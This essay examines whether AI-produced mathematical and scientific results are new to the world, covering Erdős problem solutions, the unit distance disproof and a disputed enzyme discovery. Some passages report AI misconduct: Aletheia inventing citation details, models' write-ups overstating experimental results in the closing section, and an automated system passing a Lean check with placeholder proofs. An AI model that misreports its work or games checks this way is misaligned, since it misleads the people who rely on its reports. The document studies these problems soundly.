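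If a stronger system solved half of the 70 problems that had earlier solutions and a tenth of the 630 that didn't, it would produce 35 old solutions and 63 new ones, and the share of old solutions would fall to 36%. Aletheia's 9 old solutions out of 13 are therefore a poor guide to the share to expect from better systems. The share should also be lower for famous problems, such as the unit distance problem that an OpenAI model settled in 2026, because many experts would know of an earlier solution if one existed.

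### Problem 397 and an olympiad selection test

Problem 397 concerns the central binomial coefficients $\binom{2m}{m}$, the number of ways to choose $m$ objects from $2m$. It asks whether two products of these numbers, with no factor used twice, can be equal in only finitely many ways. One such equality is

$$\binom{6}{3}\binom{8}{4}\binom{100}{50} = \binom{4}{2}\binom{12}{6}\binom{98}{49}$$

The first two factors on the left multiply to $20 \times 70 = 1{,}400$, and those on the right to $6 \times 924 = 5{,}544$. The remaining factor on the left is 3.96 times the one on the right, and $1{,}400 \times 3.96 = 5{,}544$.

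Aletheia found a formula that produces infinitely many equalities of this kind. For any whole number $k \ge 3$, the values of $m$ on the left are $k$, $2k-2$ and $8k^2-8k+2$, and those on the right are $k-1$, $2k$ and $8k^2-8k+1$. The example above uses $k = 3$. Checking the general formula takes a few lines of algebra, because neighbouring central binomial coefficients have a simple ratio:

$$\binom{2x}{x} \Big/ \binom{2x-2}{x-1} = \frac{2(2x-1)}{x}$$

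While the team was still checking its results, other people found the same counterexample using GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic that writes computer-checkable proofs. The problem then turned out to be essentially the same as Problem 3 on the first day of China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a question that a commenter in an online discussion of the test had called "too easy".

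Two AI systems had produced the same solution, both at least 13 years after it had appeared in the literature. Their agreement supports the solution's correctness but is little evidence of its novelty. The test question may have been in both models' training data, or capable solvers may tend to find this formula. Feng and colleagues could have used their internal logs to prove that Aletheia found the solution before the other AI system did, but they gave up any claim to priority.

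### "Subconscious plagiarism" and the reasoning logs

Feng and colleagues use the term "subconscious plagiarism" for a model reproducing something it learned in training without acknowledging the source. This doesn't require a subconscious or an intention to copy, because training can store a solution, or enough of one to reproduce it, in the network's weights without a usable record of where it came from.

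The team checked for copying by inspecting Aletheia's logs, which record its written reasoning and the sources it consulted. For Problem 659, they confirmed that it had not opened a 2014 blog post with nearly the same solution. Aletheia therefore didn't copy from that page during the run, but the model could still have learned the solution in training, from the post or another text that repeated it.

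The logs for Problem 1089 look more suspicious. The problem is to find how many points in a high-dimensional space guarantee a given number of different distances between them. Bannai and Bannai had answered it in a remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without knowing that Erdős had asked. Aletheia never opened that paper, but its reasoning repeatedly mentioned the 1983 sequel, which has a very similar title and authors. Feng and colleagues classify the answer as an independent rediscovery under their rules but call it a very likely case of subconscious plagiarism.

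Problem 935 offers the best evidence against copying from a particular source. It asks about consecutive whole numbers with large "powerful parts". The powerful part of a number is what remains after dividing out the primes that appear only once in its factorisation, so the powerful part of $24 = 2^3 \times 3$ is 8. Aletheia used the equation $x^2 - 8y^2 = 1$, whose solutions give pairs of consecutive numbers, such as 8 and 9 or 288 and 289, that equal their own powerful parts. It then showed that the number after such a pair can be divisible by the square of an arbitrarily large prime.

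Van Doorn had posted the same construction in a comment on 20 November 2025, less than two weeks before the sweep began. That comment cannot have been Aletheia's source, because it was written after the underlying model's training cutoff and the logs show that Aletheia did not visit the page. But the argument is well known to experts, and the team considers it a graduate-level exercise. The model may well have learned the method from textbooks, and van Doorn may have too.

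This case also shows that a close match doesn't prove copying, because two solvers can independently find the same construction when a question has a natural solution.

A model's references don't settle whether its solution is original either. Aletheia's solution to Problem 652 cited a theorem from a 1992 paper that the team could not find, and gave the wrong exponents for a similar theorem from 1998. For Problem 1105, Aletheia made up publication details for a manuscript that was still unpublished. So a missing citation is weak evidence that a solution is original, and a citation may not show where the argument came from.

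Aletheia itself linked five of the nine old solutions to the literature, and people found the earlier solutions for the other four. The experiment can't show whether Aletheia had any internal signal that those four were old, because the team neither asked it to estimate novelty nor examined its activations.

### Why a formal proof doesn't help

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs that a computer can check step by step. If a proof passes this check, the stated theorem follows from the axioms. This is useful when readers disagree about a proof. Four of the five mathematicians who graded Aletheia's original solution to Problem 1051 accepted it, but the fifth thought one step lacked rigour, and they could not settle the disagreement by discussion. The team used the output of another run for the paper, and a team member later wrote a Lean version of the solution.

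Lean has no information about who else has proved the theorem. It would accept the same proof of Problem 397 whether someone wrote it in 2012 or 2026. A proof checker could detect an exact match with a theorem in its own library, but only a tiny part of the mathematical literature is available in Lean.

A formal proof also shows only that the statement someone entered is true. If that statement differs from what Erdős meant, as in 50 of Aletheia's 63 technically correct answers, the computer will still accept a valid proof. A person has to check that the formal statement matches the intended question and search for earlier solutions.

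A known result can also have a new proof. After someone announced an AI solution to Problem 281 as new, mathematicians found an earlier solution in the literature. The AI's argument was different, so its proof may still have been new. A count of newly solved problems leaves out such proofs.

### Whether people do the same

People rediscover results too. Sawhney and Sellke describe mathematicians working on problems that others had already solved, and Bannai and Bannai answered Erdős's question without noticing that they had. People can also reproduce a forgotten idea and believe it is their own, which psychologists call cryptomnesia. Rediscovery alone therefore doesn't show that a solver lacks originality, and rediscovering a difficult result is evidence of ability.

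Feng and colleagues nevertheless think this happens more often with AI. In their experience, mathematicians' results very rarely turn out to be redundant in this way today. They attribute the pattern in AI work partly to the simplicity of the solutions, which would not attract attention if a person had found them. An AI solution to an Erdős problem can become news even if it is simple.

Their comparison rests on professional experience rather than a count, and mathematicians and AI systems work under different conditions. Mathematicians usually choose problems in a field they know, and colleagues or referees may recognize an old result before it becomes public. Aletheia attempted every open problem on the list, including many that no specialist had examined closely. A fairer test would give both groups the same obscure problems and the same time to search the literature, then have independent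 experts check whether each correct solution had appeared before. The current evidence doesn't show that a model is more likely than a person to mistake an old solution for a new one.

A system that can attempt 700 problems in a week can produce candidate solutions much faster than experts can check whether they were already published. Feng and colleagues point out that claims about AI accelerating mathematics often leave out the time people spend checking proofs and looking for possible plagiarism.

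### An enzyme system and unpublished research

A thorough search can settle many of these cases because the earlier solution has been published. A 2026 biology dispute, however, involved unpublished earlier work.

On 23 September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) said Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 copies of Claude spent 21 hours searching DNA databases and reported an unusual arrangement in viruses that infect bacteria: an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, a partner gene, and a long series of repeated DNA units. Anthropic compared the layout to CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool. Earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, so Anthropic's claim of novelty was about the arrangement around it. The arrangement's function is unknown.

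In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, an Anthropic technical report, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues write that Claude noticed the repeats by reading the DNA directly. They attribute this to internal signals in the model that respond to repeated DNA. Such signals can help a model notice an unusual sequence, but they respond to the sequence itself and would be the same whether or not another laboratory had already described it.

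Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had studied the same enzymes since 2022 and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had not published its findings, but it had shared unpublished information with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), which draws on reporting by *The New York Times*, describes Mestre's concern that this information had been used to train later models.

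Anthropic replied that it knew of no previously published work describing the system. It also said that Claude was not trained on user transcripts and that Anthropic's molecular biology team had no access to them.

In later comments to CNN, Mestre called the two results "essentially the same finding". According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), he did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the work and said he could not show that it had. He thought it more plausible that the search had relied on more existing scientific knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

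The technical report gives some support to the point about human direction, but only for part of the project. According to Bot Mutiny, the search ran without human intervention until Claude delivered its written reports. Anthropic's scientists then directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code.

Both sides' main statements could be true. If the Copenhagen team found the arrangement first and Claude's training data contained no description of it, the finding had corpus novelty but not world novelty. Both groups could have seen the same pattern in DNA databases, much as Aletheia and van Doorn reached the same construction.

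Even a perfect literature search could not have settled the question, because it would have missed the unpublished work. Dated drafts and analyses from Copenhagen could show who noticed the repeats first, but determining whether the information had reached Claude would require records of the model's training data and of everything the agents could access during the search.

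## The unit distance disproof: a new result made from known parts

In May 2026, an OpenAI model settled the unit distance problem, one of the best known on the Erdős list. Erdős posed it in 1946 and later offered $500 for a solution. In Alon, Bloom and colleagues' *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, Noga Alon writes that probably every mathematician working in combinatorial geometry has thought about it. The solution relies heavily on published number theory, so it is a test case for whether a recombination of known results can be new to the world.

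### Counting pairs on a grid

The problem is to find the largest number of pairs among $n$ points in the plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give $n-1$ pairs, and a square grid with unit spacing gives about $2n$. Erdős saw that a finer grid gives more. If neighbouring points are 1/5 apart, a point is one unit from the points five steps along its row or column, and from those three steps across and four up, because $3^2 + 4^2 = 5^2$. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* compares several spacings, and the counts are easy to work out for a 16 by 16 grid.

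| Spacing | Points one unit from a given point, far from the edge | Pairs in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 480 |
| 1/5 | 12 | 976 |
| 1/√65 | 16 | 912 |

The finest grid has fewer pairs than the middle one because more neighbours fall outside it. Erdős obtained about $n^{1 + C/\log\log n}$ pairs, for some constant $C$, by choosing the spacing well as the grid grows. The extra exponent shrinks towards zero as $n$ increases. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$ the number of pairs stays below $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ once $n$ is large enough. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, is about $n^{4/3}$.

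OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that its model had disproved the conjecture. For some fixed $\delta > 0$ and infinitely many $n$, the model constructed arrangements of $n$ points with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs of points at unit distance. Its proof gave no value for $\delta$. A simplified version by Alon and colleagues gives about $6 \times 10^{-38}$, so small that $n^\delta$ reaches 2 only when $n$ has about $5 \times 10^{36}$ digits. Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote that paper, then sharpened every step and reached 0.014114, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). Any fixed positive $\delta$, however small, contradicts the conjecture.

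### Fixed primes in a growing number field

Erdős's grid can be described with the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form $a + bi$, where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers and $i$ is the square root of −1. Two points are one unit apart when their difference has absolute value 1, and prime numbers supply such differences. For example, 5 factors as $(2+i)(2-i)$. The two factors have the same absolute value, so their quotient has absolute value 1:

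$$\frac{2+i}{2-i} = \frac{3+4i}{5}$$

This is the step of three across and four up. Other primes, such as $13 = (3+2i)(3-2i)$, provide more steps but require a finer grid. Erdős's construction needs ever larger primes, and refining the grid to use them cancels nearly all the gain.

The model replaced the Gaussian integers with numbers from larger number fields, which extend the ordinary fractions. In a suitable field of degree $2f$ (the degree measures the extension's size), one prime splits into $f$ pairs of factors instead of one pair. With $k+1$ options for each pair, there are $(k+1)^f$ combinations. Some don't yield usable numbers, but this reduces the count by at most a factor of $r^{2f}$, where $r$ is the same for all the fields. The simplified proof uses the prime 101 and $r = 510{,}510$. If $k$ is large enough, the gain exceeds the loss at every degree.

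Each number in such a field has $f$ complex coordinates, so the numbers form a grid in a high-dimensional space. The construction takes the points in a bounded region and keeps one coordinate of each, which gives points in the plane. The fields have the property that a number with absolute value 1 in one coordinate has absolute value 1 in all of them, so a unit step never carries a point far in any direction. For constants $A$ and $B$ that do not depend on $f$, the number of points $n$ and the number of unit pairs $P$ satisfy

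$$n \le A^f, \qquad 2P \ge B^f$$

and therefore $2P \ge n^{\log B / \log A}$. A large enough $k$ makes $B$ greater than $A$. The exponent is then above 1 and stays the same as $f$ grows, which disproves the conjecture.

The hardest part is showing that suitable fields of unlimited degree exist with $r$ fixed. Golod and Shafarevich supplied the theory in the 1960s, in their work on infinite class field towers. Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna have since built towers in which infinitely many primes split completely, which is more than the proof needs. Lenstra had also used class field towers to construct codes in 1986. The step that finds numbers of absolute value 1 resembles an argument that Ellenberg and Venkatesh published in 2007. The new idea was to let the degree grow in a problem about points in the plane.

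Sawin explains why people could easily miss this. For any fixed field, the natural calculation gives Erdős's bound again, so nothing suggests that a different field would help. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. He had also thought of increasing the degree, but considered it "a very scary dynamic" that often fails. Most other experts believed the conjecture and had little reason to look for a counterexample.

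### How mathematicians checked the proof

The model produced the argument in one run, and people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the exposition. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, mathematicians at OpenAI, asked Daniel Litt to check the proof because he knew the relevant number theory. The paper by Litt and eight others contains a complete proof that is simpler than the original; for example, it needs only one splitting prime, while the model used many. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist and one of the nine, writes that he would have recommended the result to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation".

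Checking the disproof by computer proved harder. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes two attempts to write it in Lean. One failed because Lean's libraries lacked the necessary number theory, and an automated system had filled the gap with placeholders that passed the check without proving anything. The other succeeded by assuming the two deepest results from class field theory, so the computer checked only the argument that connects those results to geometry.

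### Both a recombination and new to the world

As far as outsiders can tell, the disproof fits the definition of a recombination. Its main ingredients had all been published, though OpenAI has not released the training data that would show which of them the model had seen. The model could also search the web, so some ingredients may have come from a search instead of from training. In OpenAI's podcast *How a reasoning model cracked an 80-year-old math problem*, one of the company's researchers recalls that the model first looked up "unit" in the Cambridge Dictionary.

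The evidence that this result is new to the world is stronger than it was for the Erdős solutions that were later found in existing literature. Specialists had studied the problem for 80 years, and the nine mathematicians, who list many related uses of the same number theory, report no earlier disproof. An unpublished one is possible but would be surprising. The result is therefore almost certainly both new and a recombination.

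It is more useful to ask how far the combination was from what experts already had. Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. He proposes three hints for the disproof: look for a counterexample, generalize the best known construction, and try number fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. More might be needed, but he thinks the full set is fairly short. He guesses that Guth and Katz's 2015 solution of a related Erdős problem would need many more hints, because it introduced several surprising ideas.

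Some evidence supports his estimate. Understanding AI reports that a mathematician, Xiao Ma, got the publicly available GPT-5.5 to disprove the conjecture by giving it a small hint. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, believes that a group with their expertise would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent studying the model's. But nobody had a reason to assemble that group. A short set of hints can therefore lead to a result that people miss for decades, especially if the first hint contradicts what they believe.

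### Problem 1196 and the Jacobian conjecture

Problem 1196 on the Erdős list concerns primitive sets, in which no number divides another. Erdős gave each such set a score, the sum of $1/(a \log a)$ over its members $a$. He conjectured that the maximum score falls toward 1 as the set's smallest member grows. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that Liam Price, a 23-year-old without advanced training in mathematics, gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt and received a proof.

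The proof used a formula that was well known in related areas but that nobody had applied to this kind of question. The mathematician Terence Tao said that people who had worked on the problem "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". The model's text was poor, so experts had to work out what it meant. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports that the argument takes less than a page. Unlike the unit distance disproof, it confirmed what Erdős expected, and it needed none of that result's advanced mathematics.

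The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, states that a map defined by polynomials has a polynomial inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. For example, the map that sends $(x, y)$ to $(x + y^2, y)$ has an inverse that sends $(x, y)$ to $(x - y^2, y)$. A counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable disproved the conjecture in three or more dimensions. Tao (July 2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, notes that it is extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. Verifying it involves calculating the determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place.

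### Sutton on generation and discovery

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in June 2026 that purely generative AI, which learns from human examples and produces similar output without evaluating it, cannot make discoveries. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he thinks generation becomes discovery only with feedback such as a checkmate, a valid proof or a program that runs. He accepts that some systems with such feedback, including AlphaGo, AlphaProof and Claude Code, are capable of "true discovery".

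One reply to Sutton is that a composition can be new even if all its parts come from past data, and the unit distance disproof is a clear example. This doesn't refute his main point. If a program that prints random strings of symbols happened to print a proof of an open conjecture, the string would be new, but nobody would have discovered anything until someone or something recognized it as a proof.

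The disproof doesn't settle whether a purely generative system could do the same. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it trained the model, but describes it as a general-purpose reasoning model, a kind that developers usually train partly by reinforcement learning. The model also seems to have evaluated ideas as it worked. Arul Shankar, who read its chain of thought (the reasoning it wrote before answering), reports that it moved quickly through a wide range of ideas and became methodical once it reached the crucial one. In one passage, the model considered whether the enormous degree of some number fields might be "a source of possible counterexamples".

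In a July speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, Sutton made the broader claim that current AI models mainly pass on human knowledge and cannot discover knowledge independently (reported in Chinese by 金, 2026, in *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验*). The unit distance result contradicts this. The model relied on human knowledge throughout, but it established a fact that people didn't know and mostly believed to be false.

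The feedback Sutton has in mind also doesn't measure novelty, since a proof checker accepts any valid proof, whether the theorem is old or new. A system could meet his standard for discovery and still be unable to tell which of its discoveries are new to the world.

### Combining, exploring and transforming

The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity in *Creativity and Artificial Intelligence* (1998). Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within an established style of thinking, which she calls a conceptual space. Transformational creativity changes the rules of that space, so people can have ideas that were impossible before. She also distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. In her scheme, a combination of familiar ideas is creative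 and can be new in history.

The proof of Problem 1196 is mainly a combination, because it applied a known formula to a new question. The Jacobian counterexample looks more like exploration, since it is one object in the well-defined space of polynomial maps. The unit distance disproof is harder to classify because it combines number theory with geometry, but Thomas Bloom calls it a natural but highly nontrivial generalization of Erdős's construction, which suggests exploration.

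Whether it also transformed the space depends on how the space is defined. If the space consists of grids from a single fixed number field, Sawin's calculation indicates that the usual approach never gets past Erdős's bound, so the model had to change the rules. If the space includes everything that number theorists do with families of fields, the model stayed inside it. Shankar describes fixing the primes and varying the field as a change of perspective familiar in parts of number theory, while using a tower of growing degree is much less common. So Boden's categories help describe the result, but they can't settle whether it was "merely" a recombination.

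### Sentences in invented languages

The mathematical results do not show how much a model depends on word patterns from its training data. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* using rules for fictional languages. They described each language in ordinary English, without examples, and chose combinations of features that are rare or unknown in real languages. Following the rules therefore required output that would be unlikely given familiar word patterns.

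The researchers collected 50 outputs for each rule from each of five setups: GPT-4o, OLMo, a Llama base model, and a Qwen model with and without reasoning. For every rule, at least one setup clearly followed the instructions, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. Performance varied widely, and familiar wording still strongly influenced the output. The results are preliminary, but they are hard to explain if models only reproduce common sequences of words.

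Improbable output may still appear in the training data. A search of OLMo's public corpus could check this, at least for exact wording. Even if the output were absent, that would show less than the unit distance result does, because almost any sentence in a newly invented language is new, and much of its novelty comes from the person who invented the rules. The experiment is better evidence that a model can apply an unfamiliar rule than that it can find a worthwhile idea.

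### What the model reported about its own proof

None of these results required the model to know that its output was new. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor the paper by the nine mathematicians includes an estimate from the model of the probability that its proof was correct, or a judgment from the model, before outside checking, that the result was new. Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* notes that OpenAI released a "rewritten summary" of the chain of thought instead of the original output, so outsiders can't search the full reasoning for either one.

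According to the podcast's partial account, the researchers first asked the model to check the proof, which then seemed plausible to them, although one added that models are sometimes unreliable. The probability they mention came from a person, Sawhney, who first said the proof was definitely wrong, later gave it a 50% chance of being right, and became convinced after failing to find a mistake.

A claim of novelty from the model would have been only weak evidence of an internal novelty signal. The probability that a solution is both correct and new is

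$$P(\text{correct and new}) = P(\text{correct}) \times P(\text{no earlier solution} \mid \text{correct})$$

For a famous open problem, the second factor is close to 1. A model that remembered the problem was open and was 50% sure of its disproof should have been almost 50% sure that it had a new result. The second factor can be much lower for an obscure problem, as it was in Google DeepMind's test on the Erdős list.

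A harder test is whether a model can identify which parts of its argument are new. Wood points out that the model's paper didn't properly cite closely related work. She would take this as a sign that a human author didn't know the work, but a language model is "familiar" with it in some sense. The model may have been unable to trace its ideas to their sources, or it may only have cited them carelessly.

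OpenAI could use the model's existing attempts at the problem to test its confidence in its proofs. Given the most computing time, the model solved the problem in almost half of its attempts. Researchers could ask it after each attempt how likely its proof is to be correct, then calculate the AUROC for telling correct proofs from failed ones. Because every attempt is at the same problem, differences in subject or difficulty couldn't explain the result. The announcement reports success rates but not these probabilities. A single published success isn't enough to judge the model's confidence because, as Wood notes, it leaves out all the times that AI claimed to have a proof and was wrong.

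### Models that overstated their inventions

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, tested whether models could invent something new where experiments could measure success. The models had to invent a training method as good as a recent one that people had developed. Two of the models had not seen that method. Despite thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

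Two newer models did better, though neither fully solved the task. Both had already been exposed to the human method, so their scores reflect recall as well as invention.

The overstatements are direct evidence that a model's account of new work can be unreliable even when experiments provide feedback. They are about how well the methods worked, so they don't show how well the models judge novelty. They also come from only two models and one task. A model may exaggerate in a write-up because it misjudged its results or because it wrote persuasively about results it had judged correctly. Researchers could distinguish these causes by asking the model to predict the size of the method's gain before it is independently measured, then comparing that prediction with both the measured gain and the claim in the write-up.
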